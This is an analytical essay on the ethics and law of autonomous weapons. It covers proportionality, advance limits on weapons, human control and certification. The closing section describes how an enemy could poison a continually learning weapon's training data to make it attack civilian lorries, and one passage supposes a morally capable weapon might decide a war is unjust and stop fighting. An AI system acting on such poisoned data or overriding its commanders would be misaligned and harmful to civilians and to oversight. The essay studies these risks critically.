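Ramos concludes that AI should inform decisions to kill in close ground combat but never make them, because soldiers infer intent from behaviour and social cues while computers only compare patterns. His own story fits this argument awkwardly, because he understood the mission, had experienced men around him, and read the context carefully, but apparently didn't know who was where. He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But every input he had supported the same conclusion, so the software would have needed another source, such as the positions of his own men.

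Schmitt and Thurnher give two similar cases. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American F-15 pilots flew close enough to look at two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. Human pilots also fire missiles at aircraft far beyond visual range, where they cannot see how anyone is behaving, and nobody seriously claims that such weapons are unlawful in themselves.

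These cases justify comparing machines with real soldiers, and *Beyond the Ban*, a defence of autonomous weapons co-written by the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, makes the same comparison. The failures were in identifying a target, and a machine with better data may well do better at that. But the cases do not show that context is useless, because a machine that identified every aircraft correctly would still need someone to decide whether shooting one down was worth the harm.

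### A bridge at eight o'clock and at two

The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) of the Protocol prohibits attacks whose expected harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack is judged by what the attacker could reasonably foresee. In Schmitt and Thurnher's example, an attacker who reasonably expects five deaths but unpredictably causes fifteen has not broken the rule if five would not have been excessive.

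Machines can already help estimate the expected harm. American forces use the collateral damage estimate methodology, which accounts for the weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the construction of nearby buildings and the likelihood that civilians are inside. Schmitt and Thurnher see no reason why a weapon could not run such a calculation. But the result only determines how senior an officer must approve the strike. That officer still has to judge whether the harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, so he needs to know what that advantage is.

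The advantage of a strike is how much it improves the operation's likely outcome. No sensor can measure this, as an invented example shows. At eight in the evening, an enemy armoured column is due to cross a bridge overnight and attack a town at dawn. The defenders need another day to prepare. Destroying the bridge would probably delay the column long enough, but planners expect the blast to kill six civilians in the houses beside it. At two in the morning, the enemy sends the column by a route that does not use the bridge.

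| | Eight in the evening | Two in the morning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the column arrives in time, bridge standing | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance that the column arrives in time, bridge destroyed | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Reduction that the strike achieves | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Expected civilian deaths | 6 | 6 |
| Camera image of the bridge | Bridge, houses, no tanks | Bridge, houses, no tanks |

No formula converts a 0.60 reduction into a permitted number of deaths, and commanders could reasonably disagree about the strike at eight. It is hard to imagine a reasonable commander defending it at two, when six people would die to remove a small chance that the column turns back. Yet the bridge, the houses and the people in them are the same in both cases, and so is everything a weapon circling overhead could record.

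If the advantage fell to zero, the strike would fail an earlier test. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge that no longer matters to anyone's operation is a civilian object, and deliberately attacking it is unlawful even if nobody is nearby. A tank nearly always meets this condition, but a bridge, a road or a house becomes a military objective because of how somebody is using it or plans to use it, so even the rule of distinction can depend on the plan.

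The attacker's own plan can also change. If the commander decides at midnight to send his troops across the bridge in a counter-attack, destroying it would hurt his side, even though the enemy has not moved.

### Setting the value beforehand

Schmitt and Thurnher accept that military advantage always depends on context. An attack on a command post that would kill five civilians is easier to justify early in a war than when the enemy is already collapsing, and destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops gives more advantage than destroying one far behind the lines. They doubt that machines will soon be able to assess advantage well on their own, but argue that machines do not have to, because a commander can decide beforehand how much civilian harm a type of target justifies and program that figure into the weapon.

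A commander could set a limit of one expected civilian death per tank, which Schmitt and Thurnher consider generally reasonable in intense fighting. If even one death would be too many at that stage of the war, the commander would not send the weapon. They add that a fixed limit must be very conservative unless people can change it before launch, or by radio while the weapon is searching. Later weapons might adjust the limit themselves under rules written by people, for example raising it for a concentration of tanks or a tank heading toward the front. The commander remains responsible throughout. Schmitt and Thurnher also stress that the law requires reasonable judgements, not perfect ones, whether a person or a machine makes them.

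This is a good answer to the claim that machines cannot apply the proportionality rule. If the weapon is set to attack only when it expects no harm to civilians or their property, it cannot break the rule however little the target is worth, provided its estimate of the harm is sound. But an enemy can then protect a tank by parking it next to a house.

Any limit on deaths above zero depends on an assumption about the plan. A limit of six deaths for the bridge can be defensible at eight o'clock and wrong at two if the plan changes in between. Rules that adjust the limit automatically help only with changes that show up in sensor data, and that data can mislead. A concentration of tanks may be an assault force or a repair yard, and a tank driving away from the front may be retreating or on its way to attack somewhere else.

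A limit on expected deaths per target also ignores the total. If destroying each of twenty tanks is expected to kill one person, destroying them all is expected to kill twenty. Destroying the twentieth tank may be worth much less than destroying the first if the loss of the other nineteen has already stopped the enemy's attack. To allow for this, somebody has to keep track of what all the weapons have achieved and what the operation still needs.

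Adjusting the limit by radio moves that work to headquarters, which has the plan. But a staff with 50 weapons in the air and 30 changes to the plan in an hour has 1,500 combinations of weapon and change to consider. Most are irrelevant, and a computer could discard many. But if a column is rerouted forty kilometres from a bridge, only someone who remembers why the bridge was a target will readily see whether the change matters to the weapon assigned to it.

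### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 of the Protocol sets out the duty of precaution. Several of its requirements apply before launch, when people can use what they know. Schmitt and Thurnher illustrate the duty to verify targets where feasible with the example of sending an unmanned aircraft to locate enemy forces before releasing an autonomous weapon into the area. Whether that is feasible depends on the rest of the operation, since the aircraft may be more useful elsewhere, perhaps to protect other civilians.

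Attackers who can choose between targets that offer a similar advantage must pick the one that endangers civilians least. If the aim is to interrupt the enemy's communications for a few hours, cutting a power line may do as well as bombing a substation near houses. A planner who knows the aim can consider the power line, which a weapon programmed only to recognise substations could not identify as an alternative.

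Attackers must also choose the means of attack that will do the least harm without giving up military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher regard this requirement as the key to the controversy. Using an autonomous weapon is illegal if it would probably harm more civilians than an available human-controlled weapon that would work as well and put its operator at no significant risk. They add that the autonomous weapon can also be the less harmful of the two, and that a complete ban might then force an attacker to use the more harmful one.

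Even after launch, an attack must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm will be excessive. The Protocol assigns most of the other precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", but it does not specify who must carry out this one. That hardly matters with a crewed aircraft, because headquarters can call the pilot and the pilot can look out of the window. With an autonomous weapon, the relevant information can be split between the staff and the weapon. At two in the morning, the staff know that the bridge has lost its value but may have no way to reach the weapon. If a school bus then stops on the bridge, the weapon's camera may register it, but its software may have no instruction to stop for a bus.

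Without a working link, the commander must judge at launch how likely the plan is to change before impact. In a simple model, important changes happen at random, once every twelve hours on average. The chance of at least one during a flight of t hours is then 1 − e^(−t/12), which is about 1.4% for a ten-minute flight and 39% for a six-hour patrol. A commander can reasonably accept the lower risk for an important target. With the six-hour patrol, there is a good chance that his judgement will be out of date when the weapon strikes. This is one reason for the limits many governments favour on the area and duration of such weapons' operation.

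### Why following the law is hard

Kevin Schieman, a philosopher at the US Military Academy, believes people underestimate this difficulty because they are so good at following rules themselves. In *LAWS and the Law* (2024), he responds to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who has argued that armies should build lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) if the machines could obey the laws of war more reliably than soldiers do. Schieman accepts this aim and asks what obeying those laws would involve.

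He begins with the variety of rules. A computer command such as "if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right" is completely concrete, so anyone who understands it knows how to apply it. But each command covers very little, so an operating system may need around 100 million lines of code. A moral rule against harming people is short and covers countless situations, but the reader has to work out how to apply it. Laws range between these extremes. Some forbid, some require and some permit, and a soldier has to combine them.

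The words in the rules also vary in meaning. Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. This restricts commanders severely if "reasonable" is interpreted strictly, and hardly at all if it is interpreted loosely. Schieman cites research finding that people judge reasonableness by social norms and context, so its meaning may differ between communities. He compares the problem to telling his son not to hit people. The instruction has exceptions, but when he tries to spell them out, he uses phrases such as "strictly necessary", which are as vague as the word he was trying to explain.

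Finally, applying one law means weighing it against other laws, past cases and the situation, any of which may turn out to matter. Schieman calls this the problem of global reasoning. For example, the Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have long read this as a ban on assassination in wartime, which a reader could not work out from the sentence alone.

His best example concerns ambulances. The First Geneva Convention makes the red cross and red crescent the signs of protected medical staff and vehicles. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often let soldiers fire on unmarked vehicles, even some that seemed to be treating the wounded, because fighters used such vehicles to carry away weapons and intelligence after a battle. A machine could follow both rules exactly and still destroy a vehicle that was saving lives, the kind the convention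 was meant to protect. Some lawyers would object that medical vehicles are protected because of their function and that the emblem only makes this protection visible. That makes the machine's task harder, since function is harder to detect than a red cross.

Judging whether the strike on the bridge is legal also requires global reasoning, because the answer depends on the route of an armoured column, which no law about bridges mentions.

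Schieman has some sympathy with the reply that commanders only need machines whose behaviour complies with the law, whether or not the machines follow it in any deeper sense. But he worries that a system trained on examples of lawful conduct would learn something that merely resembles the rule. It might learn not to target civilians, other things being equal, although the law contains no such qualification. Nobody can inspect the system to see which rule it has learned, so the difference might appear only in a situation unlike the training examples. He does not claim that the problem is insoluble, and he notes that larger language models had begun to show unexpected abilities. A current model can explain the word "reasonable" quite well, but that does not establish that it will apply the word consistently when choosing targets.

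Schmitt and Thurnher's proposal avoids much of this because the commander, rather than the weapon, interprets the law and turns the result into concrete instructions of the kind that Schieman agrees machines can follow. The proposal then depends on those instructions staying right until impact.

### Where advance decisions hold up

Knowing what the attack is for matters least for anti-submarine weapons. The American CAPTOR mine, a torpedo in a capsule on the seabed, attacked only submerged enemy submarines. Sparrow notes that it was very unlikely to hit one that had surrendered, since submarines normally surface to do so. Civilians are almost never present, and an enemy submarine is a military objective regardless of the plan. Much the same is true of missiles aimed at other missiles or at combat aircraft. Ramos, despite his objections, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude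 and on the open ocean. A short flight helps in every case because it leaves less time for the plan to change.

Judgments made before an attack are least reliable in towns. The objects there are mostly houses, roads and bridges, whose military value depends on how people are using them at the time. Many of the people are civilians, some of whom may be fighting or may have stopped. A commander who sends a weapon to search a town for six hours has to guess how these objects will be used and who will be fighting when the weapon attacks.

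A tank in a village is an intermediate case. It is almost certainly a lawful target, and a weapon limited to zero expected civilian harm could attack the same tank in an empty field without knowing anything about the mission. If a family is sheltering in the next house, that limit would make the weapon hold fire, even if the tank is shelling a hospital. To stop the tank, a commander would have to raise the limit, and the weapon would then need some way to tell a tank that is shelling a hospital from one with no fuel and no crew.

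## Is it enough to follow the rules, or must whoever kills understand the reasons?

An attack can pass every legal test and still be part of a war that nobody should have started. Philosophers disagree about whether the soldiers who carry out such an attack do anything wrong. The answer affects how much a machine in their place would need to understand.

### Must a fighter judge the war?

Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), separates the justice of a war from how it is fought. Leaders are responsible for starting the war, and soldiers for how they fight. On this view, as Lazar (2017) summarises it in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, soldiers fight permissibly, whatever their side's aims, if they target only combatants and keep unintended harm to civilians proportionate. *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* quotes Walzer's phrase that soldiers on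 both sides have "an equal right to kill".

Jeff McMahan, the leading critic of this view, denies that the two sides are equal. Suppose one country invades another without good cause. A soldier who defends his town threatens only people who have no right to be there, so he keeps his right not to be killed. An invader who shoots him does wrong, even while obeying every rule about how to fight. According to *The Morality and Law of War*, critics of this school hold that people become liable to attack when they are responsible for contributing to a threat of unjustified harm. If they are right, a soldier should judge whether a war is just before fighting in it.

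On Walzer's view, a weapon that contains no information about the cause of the war is no worse placed than a soldier who never thinks about it. But his view doesn't excuse ignorance about the purpose of a particular attack. An officer who accepts it completely still has to know why a bridge matters tonight before deciding whether destroying it is worth six lives.

On McMahan's view, fighters have a duty that a weapon cannot perform. The weapon does no wrong by failing to perform it, because it is unable to judge, so the duty falls entirely on the people who send it. They already had that duty, but using machines instead of soldiers removes a check on them, because a government that needs thousands of soldiers for an unjust invasion has to worry that some will refuse to go. McMahan's view also makes proportionality harder to satisfy. If it would be wrong for a side to win, it is hard to see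 how bringing its victory closer could justify killing civilians.

### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

Walzer's soldiers may ignore the cause of the war, but they still have to make moral judgements while fighting it. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, argue that no machine can do this. They wanted an objection that better sensors could never remove. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a critical blog post about the paper, sets out their first argument like this:

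1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if someone can codify that judgement, meaning reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. So an autonomous weapon cannot exercise it.

Purves and colleagues draw most of their support for premise 2 from other philosophers. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, applying it mechanically would sometimes strike us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement uses general principles at all. Even philosophers who favour rules tend to concede that rules have limits. The paper quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote that nobody can frame rules of conduct that need no exceptions.

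Paul Scharre describes a case of this kind in *Army of None* (2018), his book on autonomous weapons. In 2004 he was a US Army Ranger with a sniper team in the mountains near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. A girl about five or six years old came out of a village with some goats and walked slowly around the team, watching them. The soldiers heard what they later realised was her radio, and Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left. When the team discussed what to do if it happened again, nobody suggested shooting her.

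Scharre believes that shooting the girl would have been lawful, because she was scouting for the enemy and the laws of war set no minimum age for taking part in hostilities. If so, a robot that followed those laws perfectly would have killed her. Some lawyers would reply that soldiers must not kill a child they can safely detain, which would make the shot unlawful. But the soldiers knew that shooting her would be wrong without having to settle the legal question.

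A programmer who heard this story could add a rule against firing on small children. That would protect the girl but not, say, a farmer who carried the radio because the Taliban were holding his family hostage. If McDowell is right, the programmer could keep adding rules and never cover every case.

Premise 1 is weaker. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that a machine could infer principles from many sample cases, without a programmer writing any down, or could emulate a human brain. I think this objection shows that "codify" is ambiguous. If it means writing principles that people can state and follow, McDowell's argument supports premise 2, but premise 1 is false of machines that learn. If it means running as any kind of program, premise 1 is true, but McDowell gives no reason to accept premise 2, because he was writing about rules, not networks with billions of numerical settings.

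The argument therefore works against weapons that follow a written target profile. The only objection it leaves against learned systems is Schieman's worry that nobody can tell which rule the machine has learned.

Even if the argument is sound, it does not show that armies should prefer soldiers to machines. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical soldier who has good moral judgement but is slow and misreads the battlefield, and so attacks the wrong target 20% of the time. A machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time, so choosing the soldier means 15 more wrongful attacks in every 100. Purves and colleagues accept that machines might make fewer mistakes about the facts and in carrying out decisions, but they reply that whoever kills must also do so for the right reasons.

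### Would a flawless machine still do wrong?

Purves and colleagues' second argument draws on the just war tradition, in which Augustine and Aquinas cared about a soldier's intentions as well as his actions. In one example, a racist enlists in a just war because he longs to kill people of a certain ethnic group. He shoots only lawful targets, but most people would still find it disturbing to send him. In another, a sociopath also keeps every rule but is unmoved by any moral reason for keeping them. Purves and colleagues think we should be uneasy about him too, and that an autonomous weapon resembles him. On the theories of action they favour, acting for a reason requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that a machine does not have.

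They anticipate the objection that armies already contain some sociopaths, and answer that failing to screen out a few is different from deploying them in large numbers as a policy.

This argument does count against a machine that never errs, since even perfect target selection would not supply the missing reasons. But Purves and colleagues describe a strong moral reason against using such a machine that other reasons can outweigh, for instance if the machine behaved significantly better than soldiers.

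The objection that machines cannot kill for the right reasons has an odd consequence for landmines. An ordinary mine explodes under anyone. A smarter mine that could tell soldiers from children would choose whom to kill, but not for the right reasons, so the objection applies to it and not to the ordinary mine. Purves and colleagues accept this, and add that the smarter mine would still be a moral improvement because it would spare civilians. A critic could fairly question how much weight to give an objection that applies only to the safer of the two weapons.

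Two of the three later acknowledged another difficulty. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* (2020), observe that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, argues that this makes such a weapon morally preferable to real troops, who are likely to act for the right reasons but are not guaranteed to. In Young's view, a concern with reasons favours human troops only if those troops are ideal.

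Young's conclusion depends on treating a bad reason as worse than no reason. That is plausible for the racist but less clear for a frightened conscript who fires to protect a friend, because the conscript's reasons are mixed but at least include the value of the friend's life.

### Can the commander's reasons be enough?

If the weapon is only a tool, it doesn't need reasons, because the person who uses it has them. Heller argues this in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), saying that critics who object to machines deciding to kill are treating the machines as people. A weapon might run a rule such as "fire if the camera image matches the database with a probability above 95%, and otherwise keep searching". People chose that rule and launched the weapon, so in Heller's view a human decided to kill.

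The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, argues more carefully that a person who does not know which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, is not applying his intent to each attack. Heller replies that armies have long accepted not knowing such details in other kinds of attack. In "reconnaissance by fire", soldiers shoot at a suspected position to see whether anyone moves or shoots back. In barrage fire, they fire into an area without aiming at anything in particular.

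Heller's reply is convincing as a point about consistency, because anyone who rejects autonomous weapons on the grounds that the commander has no reason to kill this particular person should also reject much artillery fire. But both practices could still be unacceptable, and some people would take the comparison as a reason to object to both. Purves and colleagues would also deny that the weapon is a mere tool, since it is designed to distinguish between targets on its own.

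Skerker and colleagues use a version of Walzer's equality between soldiers to try to explain why the machine's part in the killing matters. They begin with the police, arguing that residents give up the right not to be arrested by officers who follow due process, because everyone's safety depends on the police being able to work. Soldiers on each side likewise give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and gain permission to attack in return. The arrangement must apply equally to both sides because no international body can enforce a ruling on whose war is just.

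They argue that only someone capable of having duties can hold permission to kill, because using it well involves deciding when not to. A landlord may have the right to evict a tenant but choose to wait if the rent is late because of a serious illness. A machine cannot weigh that choice, and in their view it cannot grasp the value of a life because it has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality. A commander therefore cannot transfer his permission to a machine, and he breaks the agreement between soldiers if he sends one to kill.

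A rifle cannot hold a permission to kill either, and nobody thinks it needs one. So the argument works only if an autonomous weapon has enough agency to need permission but too little to receive it. Skerker and colleagues raise a similar dilemma for Sparrow, who claims that the machine's agency breaks the moral relationship between the person who launches it and the person it kills. They doubt that anything less than a full moral agent could break that relationship, and a full moral agent could itself answer for the killing. They offer their own account as an explanation of why many people find these weapons repugnant, and do not say whether it should outweigh the lives that the weapons might save.

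### Soldiers as they are

All these arguments compare the machine with a soldier who appreciates moral reasons and acts on them. Heller mainly objects that this soldier hardly exists. He draws on decades of psychological research into how biases, fear, anger and physical limits distort decisions, especially in danger. Few people in a firefight contemplate the meaning of taking a life, he writes, and most just want to survive. Fighting from a distance doesn't necessarily make people more thoughtful, and he quotes one drone pilot who compared remote combat to a video game.

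In addition to psychological evidence, *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* cites a US Army medical survey from the Iraq War, which found disturbing numbers of war crimes that troops admitted committing, or had seen and not reported. Arkin's case for robots rests mainly on this survey.

Heller also answers the claim that machines are dangerous because they lack compassion. He argues that the law does not require compassion, that compassion sometimes leads to bad results, and that anger and stress do more harm in combat than compassion does good. Scharre's story fits both sides of this argument. The soldiers let the girl go and the Taliban then found them, so their restraint had a bad result. Yet most people would still think they were right to let her go, and a weapon's lack of anger would not have given it a reason to hold fire.

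Kyle Bogosian, who served in a US field artillery unit, writes in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that soldiers do not deliberate about the ethics of each killing. They memorise rules of engagement, which he calls an algorithm for when they may use deadly force.

Bogosian's best example is an artillery strike. An officer in the field asks for fire on a position, perhaps relying on intelligence that others analysed. A fire direction centre checks the coordinates for risks to civilians and friendly troops. If it approves, it sends the firing angle to the guns, and the crews shoot. Nobody in this sequence stops to consider whether the killing is moral. If innocent people die, a commander is often blamed for poor procedures, and Bogosian sees no reason why an engineer could not be blamed in the same way. He discloses that he was starting a research proposal for the Army Research Office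 when he wrote this, but says it did not affect his opinion.

Bogosian is right that military killing is often impersonal, but people following an impersonal procedure can still understand what they are doing. The analyst in the fire direction centre may recognise the coordinates as a refugee camp that is missing from the map. A gunner may have heard on the radio that the battle is over. Either could stop and question the order without any expertise in ethics. A system that replaced every person in the sequence could reproduce all the written checks and lose these unwritten ones. How much that matters depends on how often people use them, and Bogosian's account suggests that it may not be often.

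### Whose mistake is it?

Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do. Evidence of human error is not enough to establish this forecast, because the machines make errors too.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, objects to comparing humans with autonomous weapons. Armed forces mostly plan to combine people and machines, so many errors will come from the combination. Suppose an analyst marks a warehouse as an arms store based on an old intercept. Software ranks it highly as a target, an officer approves the strike in a hurry, and a drone hits the building exactly. If the warehouse is full of families, the strike kills them even though the drone worked as intended. Blaming the analyst alone would overlook the software that made the old intercept look convincing.

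Bo adds that "accuracy" has to include recognising people who are not targets. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 people, 20 are fighters. A system that correctly identifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians would select 19 fighters and 49 civilians as targets. It could truthfully be called "95% accurate" even though 72% of the people it selected were civilians.

Heller and Bo also disagree about accountability. A soldier who kills civilians by genuine mistake usually commits no war crime. Heller infers that a lack of accountability for machines' mistakes is a concern only if it is larger than the gap that already exists for soldiers. Bo agrees that this gap exists but does not accept that it must remain. Programmers, the workers who label training data and the officers who use an AI system all influence what it does, and Bo wants the law of war crimes to take all their contributions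 into account. This would not depend on the machine understanding anything, but investigators would have to reconstruct who contributed what.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), Filler attributes any accountability gap to institutional choices. He gives the example of a Navy captain who is asleep when her ship has a negligent collision. She still loses her command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could act safely without her. Likewise, the decision an autonomous system carries out remains the commander's. Filler fears that commanders will use confidence scores and approval procedures as a "moral car wash", so that a killing feels technically authorised rather than chosen.

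Filler separates compliance from ethical judgement. An algorithm that learned to identify hostile behaviour in cities may reliably flag the same behaviour in the countryside, where it is ordinary farm life. The system is working as specified, and the person who trusted its certification without considering the change of place is responsible for the failure. Filler answers the claim that machines would obey the law more consistently than stressed soldiers by saying, "Machines do not seek revenge, but neither can they recognize mercy."

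Yet Filler does not want commanders to reject AI to escape moral responsibility. A commander who chooses a slower and less discriminating human process when a more precise system with strict limits is available accepts preventable deaths. Filler requires that the commander be able to foresee what the system will do, so he thinks a simple, predictable system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one that nobody understands.

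### Control without morality

Predictability is a test of control, and a machine can pass it without any moral understanding. The sociopath who obeys every order and every law is about as controllable as a soldier can be. A flawless weapon would be even more controllable, including when used by a government fighting a war of conquest. The argument about right reasons could therefore be correct without giving us any reason to expect such a weapon to disobey or go wrong.

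The argument about codifying moral judgement does matter for control. A commander who sends a weapon to attack enemy lookouts probably does not want it to kill a five-year-old, but may not have thought to say so. Unstated moral limits are therefore part of the specification gap.

Giving the machine moral judgement would close part of that gap, but it would also create a new way for its commander to lose control of it. An agent with the judgement that McMahan asks of soldiers would spare the girl, but its understanding of the mission might also lead it to conclude that the war was unjust and stop fighting.

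## Can people supply the understanding that the machine lacks?

People can make the moral judgements themselves and give the weapon only the resulting limits. This is the main reply to the claim that nobody can control a system that does not understand its mission. People work out what the attack is for and what would make it wrong, set the limits accordingly, and supervise the weapon where they can. This option is open to a commander who does not want a weapon that might refuse to fight.

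Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO distinguish prior control from realtime control in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023). With prior control, people decide before a moral problem arises, so they have time to think but know less about the situation. With realtime control, they decide as the problem occurs, when they know more but may have only seconds to act.

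Van Diggelen and colleagues favour settling as much as possible beforehand and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. They would let machines carry out moral decisions but never make them. A guided torpedo only carries out the decision of the crew that fired it. A naval mine set to explode at the sound of a certain ship works from a less precise description of its target, and an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat works from an even vaguer one. They admit that no clear line separates these cases. This is a problem for their rule, because the vessel's programmers could also claim to have made the decision in advance.

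### Limits on place, time and number

The target profile is the most basic limit, because it rules out everything that does not match it. Some civilian objects will match, so commanders can also restrict where the weapon searches, how long it searches, and how many times it attacks.

Suppose a weapon is searching for mobile missile launchers, and some civilian lorries also match its target profile. On average, one such lorry enters every 50 square kilometres each hour. A weapon that searches 50 square kilometres for six hours would encounter about six of them. If the commander cuts the area to 10 square kilometres and the time to one hour, the expected number falls to 0.2, even though the recognition software is no better. A limit of two attacks protects against a bad estimate, because the weapon can hit only two lorries even if the area is full of them.

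The commander bases these figures on the purpose of the mission. The search area might cover the only road from which a launcher could reach an airfield, the time limit might end when the last transport plane is due to land, and the limit of two might come from a report that the enemy has two launchers nearby. The weapon receives only the coordinates, the time and the number. If the planes land forty minutes early, it will keep searching for forty minutes after the search has stopped being necessary. A shorter time limit would reduce that risk but make the weapon more likely to run out of time before it found a launcher.

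Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, identifies a trade-off in choosing a weapon. Simple systems are easier to predict but work in fewer environments. More sophisticated systems handle more situations, but even well-trained operators find it harder to know where these systems will fail.

### Packages and directives

The crew of a warship can prepare several sets of limits and choose between them later. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how this works with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system. Before a deployment, each ship's doctrine review board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the coming mission and prepares "packages" of settings for semi-automatic and fully automatic behaviour, which the captain can then activate. A ship might carry one package for a strait full of airliners,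 which requires a person to approve every shot, and another for a missile attack on the open ocean, which lets the system fire by itself.

This combines the strengths of prior and realtime control, because the board has time to think and the captain knows what is happening now. The captain's knowledge matters because different situations can look alike to a sensor. Feldman and colleagues note that a training exercise resembles a war, although the two sides are allies. The method fails if the captain misreads the situation or no package fits it. It also needs someone in contact with the weapon to make the switch.

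In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for systems that people cannot reach or keep up with. A commander would sign this document before deployment. It would describe the system, the terrain and weather where it will operate, the missions it may carry out, the legal obligations, and who is responsible for what. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and specify which data the system must keep for later review.

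Most of the work happens during planning. A team of commanders, lawyers and engineers would watch the system in simulation at a speed people can follow. A cyber defence might take 1,000 actions in one second. Reviewing each for a minute would take almost 17 hours, which is feasible before deployment but impossible during an attack. For an undersea vehicle that does nothing of interest for weeks, the simulator would run faster than real time.

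Devitt took the idea from medicine, where patients can sign advance care directives listing the treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves. She concedes that a lot of evidence shows these directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations cover what actually happens. She hopes machines will be easier, since engineers can restrict what a machine does and it will not change its mind about the agreement.

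But a medical directive goes to doctors and relatives who can interpret it. If a patient has refused a ventilator because she fears a slow decline, a doctor may reasonably ask whether she meant to refuse one that she would need for only two days after an accident. A narrow weapon cannot interpret its directive. The document would state the commander's goals, but only people could use them, and the weapon would apply the thresholds the team had derived from them.

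Devitt's own example of an omission shows how hard the planning would be. An autonomous vessel on a secret patrol comes near a stranded boat with Australian citizens aboard, and helping them would reveal the vessel's position. A team that spent a month on the rules for using force might never have discussed rescue.

She also argues that a commander who signs a directive after receiving only part of the relevant information is not fully responsible for it, just as patients' consent is invalid if their doctors misled them.

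### Certification instead of control

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, thinks that people who demand "meaningful human control" focus on the wrong moment. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she argues that people exercise their most meaningful control when they decide in advance which targets to attack and under what conditions. She would instead demand two layers of "meaningful human certification". First, a senior person would certify that the target is legitimate. Then the weapon's makers and users would prove that it can find and strike such a target better than people would.

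Her first case is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. NATO meant to hit a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away, but the CIA supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the error. A satellite-guided bomb struck the embassy, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people.

The other case is the 1994 shootdown of two Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, in which American F-15 pilots, under time pressure, mistakenly killed all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the zone, but a second controller on the same aircraft, who was talking to the F-15s, did not know this. One government investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

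The cases support different parts of her argument. The pilots in Iraq fully controlled their missiles, so having a person present at the moment of firing does not guarantee against mistakes. In Belgrade, the error was made days earlier, and the bomb went where the Air Force had sent it. Cummings doubts that a pilot's last look would reliably catch such a mistake, because a pilot releasing a weapon is also flying the aircraft and watching for enemy missiles. But the Belgrade case also shows the limits of certification, because no test of the bomb would have found the error and the people who certified the target got it wrong. Cummings accepts this and replies that it was at least clear who was accountable.

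In 2019, she did not think certification could yet justify autonomous attacks on moving targets. Vision software of the time could mislabel a school bus lying on its side, and battlefields are full of vehicles in odd positions. Image recognition has improved since then, so her standard is now more important than her conclusion. She would require a weapon to identify targets significantly better than people do in similar circumstances, and to respond better to unexpected events.

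That is hard to prove by testing. If trained crews misidentify one aircraft in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 trials without an error to be 95% confident that the weapon does better. Testers can also miss problems. Scharre reports that eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Everyone knew about the line, but nobody had tested how the software would react to it. Scharre also reports that rigorous testing can reduce software errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at the lower rate about 2,000 errors would remain.

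Cummings would make weapon manufacturers share the burden of proof. U.S. law protects them from claims over battlefield accidents, and she wants to ban that protection.

### Weapons that keep learning

Certification depends on the weapon in the field being the same as the one that passed the test, and that may stop being true. As Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* explains, most AI systems are static, meaning they learn from fixed data before deployment. A continual learning system keeps updating itself afterward. Its certificate describes how it behaved on one date under certain conditions, so the certificate becomes less reliable with each update.

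The enemy can also influence what such a weapon learns. Suppose a weapon treats each vehicle it finds inside an enemy camp as a new example of a military vehicle, and the enemy fills the camp with old farm lorries under canvas. After some days of updates, the weapon classifies canvas-covered farm lorries as military vehicles and attacks one on a public road. Each update could look harmless on its own. If the weapon updates every night and a full test takes two weeks, any version the testers approve will already be fourteen updates out of date.

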